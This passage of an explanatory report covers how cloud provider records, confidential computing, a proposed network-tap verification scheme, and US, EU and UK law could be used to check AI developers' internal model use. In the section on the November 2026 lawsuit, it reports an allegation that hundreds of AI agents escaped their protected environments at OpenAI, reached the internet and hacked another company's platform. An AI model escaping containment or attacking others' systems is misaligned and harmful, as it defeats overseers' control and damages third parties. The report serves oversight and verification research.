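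If the two hashes match, the checker knows what software the machine started with. If the inspected software also calculated a hash of each model before loading it and recorded the time, it could issue a signed record of which models had run and when, without revealing their parameters or anyone's prompts. A developer that said its staff had stopped using a model on 1 March could support that statement with records from every relevant machine.

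The provider would help here because it knows which machines should have produced a record. If its provisioning logs listed 10,000 accelerators for the developer and signed records covered only 9,400, the developer would have to account for the other 600. Without the provider's list, a developer could submit accurate records from most of its machines and run the disputed model on the rest.

Signed proofs would not show who was using the model or why. The software could count requests from staff and customer accounts separately and sign both totals. But the developer decides who gets which account, so requests an employee made from a customer account would be counted as customer use.

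Confidential computing is already available, mainly to protect customers' secrets, but its use as a check on AI developers is much less advanced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that some versions of the necessary chip features are common, but that using them for verification poses unsolved technical problems. For instance, researchers still need a protocol that can confirm what code is running and where the model and data are, even if the operator tries to hide this. A checker today can ask a developer for proof that certain software started on certain machines, but should not expect a ready-made signed history of every model.

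### MIRI's proposal for low-trust verification

In June 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published Cankaya's design for a system that would collect evidence about individual jobs without having to trust reports from the AI chips. It is intended for an agreement between rival countries such as the United States and China. One side, called the prover, operates the data centre, and the other, called the verifier, wants to know what the machines are doing.

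The system would work as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers and calculate hashes of it.
2. The taps send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what it says the data represent.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, which check that the data fit the hashes.
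5. These computers rerun the work with the model that the prover declared and see whether they get the same output.
6. They check the work against the agreed rules and release only the result.

The prover could not invent a different history later, because the new data would not match the hashes. Rerunning the work would also reveal whether the declared model had produced the recorded answer, which power readings do not show.

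The verifier would not have to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, and each check of a false record reveals the problem, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With 300 checks, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of the records. Catching one that affects 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed depends on how rare the problem is, not on the size of the data centre. But the calculation only covers traffic that passed through the taps, so guards, inspections and electronic shielding would have to prevent the prover from bypassing the taps.

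The system could check whether staff had run a forbidden model internally, because each sampled request would have to match a declared one. It could also help identify what the work was for. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the sampled work inside the isolated computers and report only whether it broke a rule. The agents would have to judge, for example, whether a request to fix training code counted as capabilities research. Cankaya lists their accuracy and resistance to manipulation as open problems.

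*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how taps could hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre without both sides having to trust the same processor. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. Some of the parts are familiar. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for instance, has used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its network. But engineers still have to test the taps against determined attackers and find a secure way to install and power them.

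Training would be harder to cover than inference. For inference, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred accelerators, because the heaviest traffic would stay inside each group. A training run can spread across a whole cluster, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or handle the much faster connections between its machines.

Cankaya wants the system to work with existing AI chips and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. A check on one company might need fewer safeguards, because the developer and the checker may both be willing to trust the same chip manufacturer. The provider would still have to cooperate in installing the taps, and the developer would have to agree to keep the data and submit samples. The system could not recover evidence about past months when nobody captured the traffic.

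## Getting the records under United States law

A cloud provider's contract with a developer usually forbids it from giving its records to outsiders, and a federal statute may also forbid giving them to the government. The developer can remove both obstacles by consenting. Without consent, a checker needs a legal power to compel disclosure. Private plaintiffs, regulators, congressional committees and prosecutors have different powers to do this.

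### With the developer's consent

The simplest way to get the records is a letter from the developer authorising each provider to send them directly to the checker. The checker should send the letters and receive the replies, as an auditor does with a company's bank.

The consent letter should be as detailed as a preservation request and should also let the provider's engineers answer questions. A developer could consent to releasing its invoices but not its telemetry, and the checker would then have to say so in any conclusion. It also helps if the developer agrees not to withdraw its consent before the records arrive.

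The consent has to come from the provider's customer. If Microsoft rents machines from CoreWeave to run OpenAI's work, CoreWeave's customer is Microsoft, so a letter from OpenAI alone may not be enough.

Consent allows a provider to disclose the records but does not require it to. The provider may refuse because the records would reveal its prices or the design of its data centres. A developer that expects checks could avoid such a refusal by negotiating an audit clause when it signs the contract.

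If the developer refuses consent, it will probably still hear about any later demand for its records. Providers commonly promise to warn a customer about a demand, unless the law forbids it, so that the customer has time to go to court. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a law review article on government access to cloud data, reports that Amazon promises to disclose customers' content only with consent or when the law or a binding order requires it, and that Microsoft responds only to valid legal process. Providers' promises mainly protect content, so for usage records the checker should read the confidentiality clause in the developer's contract.

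### What the Stored Communications Act covers

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986. The Constitution protects people's homes from unreasonable searches, but network users have no comparable private space. *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) explains that users' most private information sits on computers that belong to someone else. The Act limits both what providers may disclose voluntarily and what the government may demand from them.

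The Stored Communications Act applies to two kinds of provider, and the relevant one here is a "remote computing service". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines the term as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Renting out accelerators is a processing service, and anyone with a credit card can rent them on demand from AWS, so this kind of rental fits the definition well.

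Negotiated deals are harder to classify. Oracle offers cloud services to the public, but it supplies the whole Abilene site to one customer under a private contract. A court could apply the Act because Oracle's business in general serves the public, or it could consider only Abilene and decide that this service is not public. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity probably falls outside the Act because it does no computing for the tenant.

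Bloomberg Law's *Uncertainty in the Cloud* calls the application of these definitions to cloud services "especially murky". Courts have sometimes read the Act broadly. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a 2018 ruling that the cruise line Royal Caribbean was a covered provider. A cautious checker would assume that the large cloud providers are covered too.

The Act separates the contents of communications from other records about a customer. The table shows how section 2703 (U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*) and section 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw) apply to the records a checker might want.

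| Record | What a government body needs | What a private party can get |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details: the customer's name and address, start date, types of service, session times, network addresses, means of payment | A subpoena | The provider may disclose them, and a subpoena can compel it to |
| Other records: accelerator-hours, machine assignments, power and network readings | The customer's consent, a warrant or a court order under section 2703(d) | The same as for basic details |
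| Contents: prompts, answers, code and other stored files | A warrant, or in some cases a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer | Nothing from the provider without consent |

Congress wrote the list of basic details with telephone and internet accounts in mind. "Session times" might cover the hours when a machine was running, and "types of service" might cover the model of chip. But the list does not include how much a customer used. An agency with only a subpoena might learn that a developer had rented accelerators from Oracle since June and which bank account it paid from, but not how many it had.

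The agency would need a section 2703(d) order or a warrant to get the number. A judge can issue a 2703(d) order only if the agency offers "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. An agency that is investigating only a civil matter cannot meet this test.

The line between contents and other records is also unclear in places. A power reading is plainly not a communication from the customer, but a developer could argue that a job name such as "unreleased-model-coding-test" is content because the customer typed it. A checker who only needs quantities can avoid the argument by asking the provider to remove such labels.

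When records are about to expire, a government body can use section 2703(f) to make a provider preserve the records it already has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. No judge has to approve this. If an agency wrote to AWS on 15 April, it could save event history going back to mid-January. The request would not cover records AWS had yet to create, and the agency would still need the right legal instrument to read the saved ones. A private party has no such power and would have to rely on goodwill, a subpoena or a court order.

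A provider may also give the government relevant records without waiting for a demand if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury.

### Private plaintiffs

Someone suing a developer can subpoena a cloud provider that is not part of the lawsuit. In federal court, the records must be relevant to a claim or defence and worth the cost of producing them, but the plaintiff does not have to prove any wrongdoing first. If the provider objects, the plaintiff has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The developer can also ask a judge to protect its confidential information.

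The Stored Communications Act is less of an obstacle for private plaintiffs than for regulators. It lets a provider give records other than the contents of communications to "any person other than a governmental entity". The developer's contract may forbid this, but these contracts normally allow disclosures that the law requires, as CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI does. So a plaintiff with an ordinary subpoena may be able to get a month of power readings that a civil regulator could not get from the same provider.

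A narrow request is more likely to survive an objection. Taking one reading a second from 100,000 accelerators would produce about 260 billion readings in a 30-day month, which a provider could reasonably call an undue burden. Hourly readings would total 72 million, which a database can handle easily. If the dispute depends on how activity rises and falls during a training run, the plaintiff could ask for hourly data for the whole month and more detailed data for a few chosen days.

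A subpoena can generally obtain only existing records. A plaintiff should therefore request power readings and hire an expert to interpret them, rather than ask for the provider's opinion on whether a computing job was a training run.

The plaintiff should seek prompts and code from the developer, because the Act does not stop customers from disclosing their own data. California courts may also let the plaintiff get them from the cloud provider. In *Snap v. Superior Court*, published in 2024, a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. The digital rights group EFF asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision, so anyone relying on it should first check whether it still stands.

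The reasoning in *Snap* could matter for the providers that the FTC staff found had access to their partners' models or planned to train on their outputs. It would not help much against CoreWeave, whose contract bars it from looking at OpenAI's data.

#### The November 2026 suit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled on the allegations.

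According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Much of that work would be internal use. If the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand evidence, the plaintiffs could try to find out how much computing power the companies put into recursive self-improvement.

The plaintiffs could get some of the providers' records without a subpoena. Google is a defendant and also rents machines to Anthropic, so they could demand its records of Anthropic's use as they would any other evidence from an opponent. SpaceX also rents machines to Anthropic, but the two SpaceX companies in the suit may not be the ones that keep the data centre records.

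Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave are not defendants, so the plaintiffs would have to subpoena them. If a provider is based outside California, the plaintiffs might also need help from a court in its home state. Most states have a standard procedure for this, but records may expire before it is complete.

Providers' records could be most useful for testing the plaintiffs' account of a particular incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. It also alleges that OpenAI discovered this only days later. A provider's network logs might show when the unusual traffic from OpenAI's machines started and stopped. Repair tickets and emails might show whether the provider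 noticed and warned OpenAI.

The records would be weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement, because they would not show which inference was used for AI research. The companies could also object that the plaintiffs do not need the records, because the case depends on how dangerous the models are, not on how many accelerator-hours the companies used. A judge might limit discovery, or end the case before discovery starts.

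### The FTC and other regulators

The clearest public example of a demand for cloud providers' records about AI developers is the FTC inquiry behind the 2025 staff report on partnerships between the two. In January 2024, the agency sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. That section allows the agency to require companies to answer questions and supply documents for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law.

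The inquiry focused on contracts, investments and rights of access, not on what was run on the chips. Its public report also took a year, far longer than AWS and Azure keep their standard activity logs. No court seems to have published a ruling on a demand for a provider's telemetry about a developer's internal use.

If the FTC asked for telemetry, a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act could object that the Act does not list a 6(b) order among the instruments that can compel its disclosure. The FTC could respond that a custom-built cluster is not a service to the public. It could also avoid the dispute by ordering the developer to download the usage files from its own accounts or to consent to the provider disclosing them. Because the files would then come through the company under investigation, the agency should check them against the contracts and payments.

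When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation. A developer's false statement about internal use could be a deceptive practice, but the FTC would have to show that the statement was likely to matter to consumers. A false promise to business customers that staff never run models on their data might meet that test, but a false remark about research schedules probably would not.

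A recipient can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the FTC refuses and the recipient still does not comply, the agency has to go to court. Courts usually enforce such demands under a lenient test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which requires that the agency have authority over the subject, the demand be reasonably definite, and the information be reasonably relevant. A request for one quarter's accelerator-hours at named sites should pass easily, unless the Stored Communications Act applies.

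Anthropic plans to sell shares, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could also investigate if the company's prospectus contained a materially false statement. The Commission can subpoena both the company and its suppliers, but the Act limits its subpoenas to cloud providers in the same way as the FTC's.

State attorneys general also count as government bodies under the Act. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas before filing a lawsuit, including to a cloud provider that has no duties under SB 53. The records would have to be relevant to a statement the law covers, such as one about how much a developer had used a risky model for its own work.

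### Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena a provider's records without suspecting anyone of an offence, as long as it is investigating a subject on which Congress could pass a law. Internal use of AI models easily meets this test, and Swenson reported that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November had stressed the need to regulate AI.

The developer would struggle to block such a subpoena in court. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed a bank for an organisation's records, and the organisation sued to block the subpoena. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects members of Congress from such suits when they are doing legitimate legislative work. The provider could refuse to comply and defend itself if Congress tried to punish it, but few companies would take that risk for a customer.

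It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can give Congress. The Act defines a governmental entity as "a department or agency of the United States" or of a state. A congressional committee could argue that it is neither, and that providers are therefore free to give it usage records. A provider that disagreed might ask the committee to get the developer's consent.

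A committee is also less bound by confidentiality than a court or the FTC. It can publish what it receives, and it does not have to honour the contract between the developer and the provider. Companies therefore often negotiate, for example by letting committee staff read sensitive documents without keeping copies. A hearing may be the only way for a checker outside government to see any of the figures.

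### Criminal investigators

Prosecutors have the strongest powers, but they need a possible crime to investigate. A false statement about internal use is not normally a crime. It could be one if the developer made it to deceive investors, or knowingly made it to a federal agency on a matter within the agency's authority.

Investigators can get only the basic details from a covered provider with a grand jury subpoena. They can get accelerator-hours, machine assignments and telemetry with a 2703(d) order, and prompts and code with a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the material contains evidence of a crime. They can obtain records other than contents without telling the customer. The provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow a 2703(d) order if the records are unusually voluminous or complying would be an undue burden. The Act also protects a provider from lawsuits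 for complying, so the developer could not sue it for breaking a confidentiality clause.

Even so, prosecutors will often approach the developer first. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) recommends, in Microsoft's summary, that prosecutors seek a company's data from the company itself when that is practical and would not jeopardise the investigation. If prosecutors suspect the developer of falsifying its account of how it used its models, they have a good reason to go to the provider instead.

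### Constitutional limits

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a private plaintiff or an auditor. When a government body demands a provider's records, the developer and the provider might each assert their own rights.

The developer has weak rights over usage records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no protected privacy in a bank's records of his account. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same idea, known as the third-party doctrine, to the numbers a caller had dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own business. Lu reasons by analogy that the Fourth Amendment probably won't protect records of computing power purchased, usage logs and provisioning details either.

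*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that doctrine. The government had used 2703(d) orders to get 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone. The Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for a week or more of such data. It reasoned that phones record their location automatically, that people can hardly do without them, and that the records reveal much about a person's private life.

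A developer could argue that its position is similar, because it cannot train a frontier model without an enormous number of machines, and telemetry records their activity every second whether or not the developer wants it to. This argument would probably fail for invoices and machine assignments, because the Court described its decision as narrow and did not overturn *Miller* or *Smith*. Accelerator-hours also reveal a company's business rather than someone's family, religion or health, and the developer chose the provider and negotiated over what the provider could measure.

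The argument would be stronger if detailed readings let investigators work out what the developer's jobs contained. Lu discusses *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that using a thermal camera to detect heat inside a house was a search. That decision relied heavily on the special protection of the home, which a data centre lacks. Still, a judge may be more willing to approve a request for hourly averages than one for a recording detailed enough to identify a model.

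*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) protects the business that holds the records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an operator who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. An ordinary subpoena gives the recipient that chance. A law that let inspectors enter Amazon's offices and read its customer logs on demand would be much more vulnerable to the same challenge.

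The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. Cloud computing has no comparable history of regulation, so a legislature should not count on a court treating it the same way.

#### Compelled monitoring

The harder constitutional question is whether the government can make a provider collect evidence it does not already have. Lu compares this with the search for child sexual abuse material online. Federal law requires platforms to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is not the bank records case, an appeals court relied on that distinction in holding that Google did not act for the government when it scanned a user's files.

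By the same reasoning, Lu thinks a cloud provider could report a training run it already knew about without becoming an agent of the government. If a law forced the provider to inspect customers' data for dangerous projects, the provider would no longer be acting for its own business reasons. A court might then treat the inspection as a government search, and customers who had encrypted their data would have a good claim that the search violated their privacy.

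Lu also raises the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts tend to tolerate laws requiring businesses to disclose plain facts, such as how much computing power a customer used and when. They may be stricter if a provider has to judge whether a customer's model could be used for malicious purposes, because that is an opinion. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would go further, since it would make the provider contradict its public promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way and no court settled the question.

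The best reply is that a useful check can work without any of the practices Lu finds most troubling. A provider that meters power at its own equipment doesn't see what is in the customer's files. Even if the government orders the metering, it may not be a search, because the customer had no protected privacy in the reading. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), when it upheld rules requiring banks to keep records and report certain large transactions.

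This reply works well for quantities but less well for finding out what internal use was for. Someone would have to read prompts or code to learn whether staff had used a model for capabilities research, and Lu's objections would then fully apply. The government could seek a warrant in a particular case, or a developer could consent to an inspection that released only the result. Lu recommends privacy-preserving methods of this kind but acknowledges that they give regulators less information.

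Some scholars also reject the First Amendment argument because they think purely functional software is not speech, so an order to write it does not force anyone to express an opinion. Lu answers that providers' encryption is both functional and expressive, because providers present it to customers as a commitment to privacy. That answer seems strained for a power meter, which has no expressive content.

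### Trade secrets, protective orders and evidence

Developers will often object that the records contain trade secrets. A rival that saw a month of telemetry could estimate the size of a training run, guess when the new model would be ready and learn how efficiently the developer used its chips. Courts take such objections seriously, but they usually restrict who can see the records rather than block disclosure altogether.

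The restriction is normally a protective order. It can limit the most sensitive files to the other side's outside lawyers and independent experts, who promise to use them only for that case. This would matter a great deal in the San Francisco suit, where the defendants compete with each other. Anthropic would not want Google's or SpaceX's staff to study its records from Amazon.

A protective order also limits what the public learns. An expert who found that a developer's statement was false could not simply send the logs to a journalist or reuse them in another investigation. Courts are more willing to open documents a judge relied on in a ruling, so the finding may become public while the underlying data stay sealed. An auditor working with the developer's consent should agree in advance on what the final report may disclose.

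To use a provider's records in federal court under the business records exception, a party must show that the provider made them at or near the time of the events, as a regular practice of its business. The custodian can establish this in a signed certificate, usually without testifying. The other side can still argue that the records are untrustworthy because of their source or how the provider prepared them. California has a similar rule.

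Automatic readings may not need this exception. Many federal courts reason that a power meter's output is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The party offering the readings must still show that the system produces accurate results. Under federal rules, a qualified person can certify this in writing, and can also certify that a copy is authentic by comparing its hash with the original's. Both certificates can start from the custodian's statement and hashes that a checker collected when preserving the files.

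An export created for a lawsuit can still qualify as a routine record if the underlying data date from the time of the events. A report that the provider writes for the lawsuit should not qualify. For example, if Amazon told a court that Anthropic's machines were "mostly serving customers" in March, a judge should treat that as an opinion that needs its own support.

If a developer named a project "internal research", an opponent could normally use that label against the developer, because the rules of evidence admit a party's own statements when the other side offers them. The developer could not rely on the same rule to prove that the label was true.

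An expert who infers the type of work from telemetry also has to satisfy the court. Federal judges consider whether someone has tested the method, how often it makes mistakes and whether the expert applied it reliably to the facts. An opposing lawyer would ask, for example, whether the results of Rahman and Tajdari's tests on small machines apply to a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The expert could answer better after testing the method on jobs of known type from the same cluster, so a checker should request records of some undisputed jobs along with the disputed ones.

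## Getting the records under European and British law and across borders

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, evaluate their models, and require changes, up to withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

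The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's preferred first step, before any use of its formal powers.

### Whom the AI Office can question

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market the "provider", so in these articles the word means the developer, not the cloud provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask the developer for the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess the developer's compliance. Only the developer or its representative has to answer, so Amazon could decline an Article 91 request for Anthropic's accelerator-hours without risking a fine. Amazon and Google also market their own models, but the Commission can question them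 under this article only about their own compliance.

The AI Office can still get many of a cloud provider's records through the developer, which it could ask for the invoices, usage files and activity logs in its accounts. A developer that leaves out one of its cloud providers risks a fine for incomplete information. But the AI Office would have no copy from the cloud provider to compare with the developer's, and it would not get the provider's internal metering data or power readings.

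If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating large-scale risks from one of the most capable models, *Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors may get access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Their access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. On rented bare metal, they could log in to the machines and read how busy the chips were. They could not read the building's power meters, because the developer has no access to those itself. The access must also be used to evaluate a model, so it would not support a general audit of how the developer divides its computing power.

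A cloud provider could volunteer its records if its contract with the developer allows it. The implementing regulation treats a firm that volunteers documents as agreeing that the Commission may later show them to the accused developer's outside lawyers and experts.

A July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added stronger powers over AI systems (products built on a model). These powers apply mainly where the same company developed both the model and the system. Officials may enter the operator's business premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They may also order the operator to retain data, which could stop a developer from letting its activity logs expire after 90 days.

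The Act's definition of "operator" covers companies that develop, distribute or use AI systems, so a firm that only rents out machines does not qualify. Officials could use these powers to enter a developer's office in Dublin, but not an Amazon data centre where the developer's model runs. Google has less protection because it both develops models and runs data centres in the EU.

### Whether the Act covers a model that only staff use

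The Act's rules on models apply to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On a plain reading, a developer has not placed a model on the market if nobody outside the company can use it.

Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, exempts a developer's own model from the model rules when the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A frontier developer's unreleased model could fit both descriptions, so the recital leaves unclear whether the rules would apply to it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own.

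The AI Office has a better argument for requesting information when the developer also sells a model in the EU. If staff used an unreleased model to write the training code for the version on sale, the AI Office could say that it needs information about that use to judge the released model's risks. It would have a much weaker case for asking about an unreleased model unconnected to any product.

The newer inspection powers cover AI systems rather than models, so they could also reach an internal coding assistant. But few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary coding assistant, so officials would rarely have a breach to investigate.

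### The e-Evidence Regulation

Criminal investigators in the EU can go to the cloud provider directly. Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a judge or prosecutor in one member state to order a service provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores them. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) gives the usual deadline as 10 days. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, the provider has 8 hours. Penalties can reach 2% of the provider's worldwide turnover.

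The type of data determines who can order it and for which crimes. The table shows how the definitions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* would probably apply to a cloud provider's records.

| Record | Likely category | Who can order or approve it | For which crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity, billing and payment data, type and duration of service | Subscriber data | A prosecutor or judge | Any |
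| Machine assignments, network traffic, other telemetry | Traffic data | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences such as cyberattacks |
| Prompts, answers, code | Content data | A judge | Same as for traffic data |

An invoice may therefore be easier to get in Europe than in the United States. American investigators need a judge's order to get records of accelerator-hours from a covered provider, whereas a European prosecutor could argue that an invoice listing those hours is billing data. Power readings are harder to classify. The definition of traffic data includes information that the provider's systems generate about a service, such as its time, duration and size, but the drafters mainly had messages and logins in mind.

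Some providers could argue that the regulation does not cover them. It covers a service that stores or processes data for its users only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Amazon's cloud as a whole clearly meets this test, but CoreWeave could say that OpenAI pays it for computing rather than storage.

The regulation can't be used for routine compliance checks. Each order has to cite the criminal law at issue, summarise the case, and be necessary and proportionate. The AI Office enforces the AI Act with administrative fines and has no power to issue these orders. A developer's false statement about internal use would justify an order only if the statement might also be a crime, such as defrauding investors.

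An order also covers only data the provider already has when the order arrives, so an investigator could not use it to monitor how a developer uses its models in the future. A separate preservation order can stop the provider from deleting data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. A company accused of a crime can also ask for an order, which might help a developer if its provider's records support its account.

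National authorities were still preparing when the regulation took effect. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) reports that in March the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not shown they had fully adopted the accompanying rules. Those rules require each provider to name an office or representative to receive orders. Salgado and colleagues warn that investigators may not know where to send an order if a provider has not named one.

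### How financial regulators supervise cloud providers

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already supervise some cloud providers directly, because an outage at one of them could disrupt many banks at once.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector in November 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They include European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* also lists Oracle's Dutch subsidiary. One of three EU financial authorities leads oversight of each company. That authority can demand documents, question staff, copy records and inspect premises, including data centres. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that does not cooperate, but can only recommend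 changes to how the company manages its risks.

The UK Treasury designated subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Bank of England and two other regulators require information from a designated company and from other companies in its group. The regulators can also appoint an expert to report on the company, and an investigator with a warrant can enter its premises. Unlike the EU authorities, the regulators can order the company to change what it does, and can ban it from serving financial firms.

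The laws limit these powers to matters of financial stability. The UK regulators can require only information that they reasonably need for their work under this part of the Act. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* confirms that their oversight does not extend to a company's wider operations. Suppose a bank's systems failed because a cloud provider had given too much power or network capacity to an AI developer's training run. The regulators could ask how much capacity the developer was using at the time, but they would have no reason to ask whether its staff or its customers were using a particular model the next day.

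Regulators also chose the companies for their importance to finance. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. CoreWeave rents machines to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but is on neither the EU's list nor the UK's. An AI regulator that wanted similar powers could start the same way, with a register of each developer's computing contracts.

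### American companies with a data centre in Ireland or Norway

Suppose an American developer rents 10,000 accelerators from an American cloud provider at a data centre near Dublin. Investigators want the accelerator-hours, machine assignments and power readings for March.

#### A request from the United States

In 2013, American prosecutors sought emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the dispute was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. That law requires any provider covered by the Stored Communications Act to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors could therefore get a cloud provider's records stored in Ireland by serving an order on its American headquarters. They would need the same kind of order as for records stored in Texas,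 because the CLOUD Act did not lower the standard.

The cloud provider might reply that its Irish subsidiary runs the data centre and keeps the records. A court would then ask whether the American parent company has the right, or in some courts the practical ability, to obtain them. If engineers in Seattle routinely open the Irish power logs, the parent would find it hard to deny that it controls them.

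A private plaintiff's subpoena can also reach records that a company controls abroad. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts, after considering the other country's interests, can order a party to a lawsuit to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids it. Judges tend to be more cautious when the company holding the records is not a party.

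Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order does not by itself allow a cloud provider to send personal data out of the EU. The transfer needs an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or another legal basis in the GDPR. The restriction applies to an activity log with engineers' email addresses, though not to a total of accelerator-hours, so the provider might have to remove the addresses before sending the log.

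The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects non-personal data as well. Article 32 requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if disclosure would conflict with EU or member state law, for example on trade secrets. Without an international agreement, the provider can comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate and allows a court to review the provider's objections and consider its interests under EU law. A section 2703(d) order would have a reasonable chance of meeting these conditions, because a judge issues it on specific facts and can narrow it. Data protection law prevails where it conflicts with the Data Act, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68*.

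Location therefore still matters, because it can give the provider a legal reason to object. But Article 32 would not protect a copy of the usage data in an American billing system. The CLOUD Act's procedure for challenging an order would not help the provider either. It covers only the contents of communications, and only when the customer is not American and the conflicting law belongs to a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

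#### A request from Europe

A French judge investigating investor fraud could send an e-Evidence order for the same records to the cloud provider's designated office in the EU. The judge could also ask for records of the developer's machines in Texas, though the provider might object that renting an American site to an American company is not offering a service in the EU.

American law would block only part of the French judge's request. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents a covered provider from giving prompts or code to a foreign authority without the customer's consent. It restricts the disclosure of other records only when the recipient is an American government body, so the provider could tell the judge how many accelerator-hours the customer used, even though it might have to refuse the same request from the FTC.

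If the judge also wanted prompts, the provider could object that handing them over would break American law, and a French court would weigh the two countries' interests. Salgado and colleagues report that the EU and the United States are negotiating an agreement on electronic evidence, which could remove some of these conflicts.

The UK already has such an agreement. Since 2022, British authorities investigating serious crimes have been able to send orders directly to American providers. But the agreement does not let them target American companies, so they could not use it to investigate an American developer.

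#### If the data centre is in Norway

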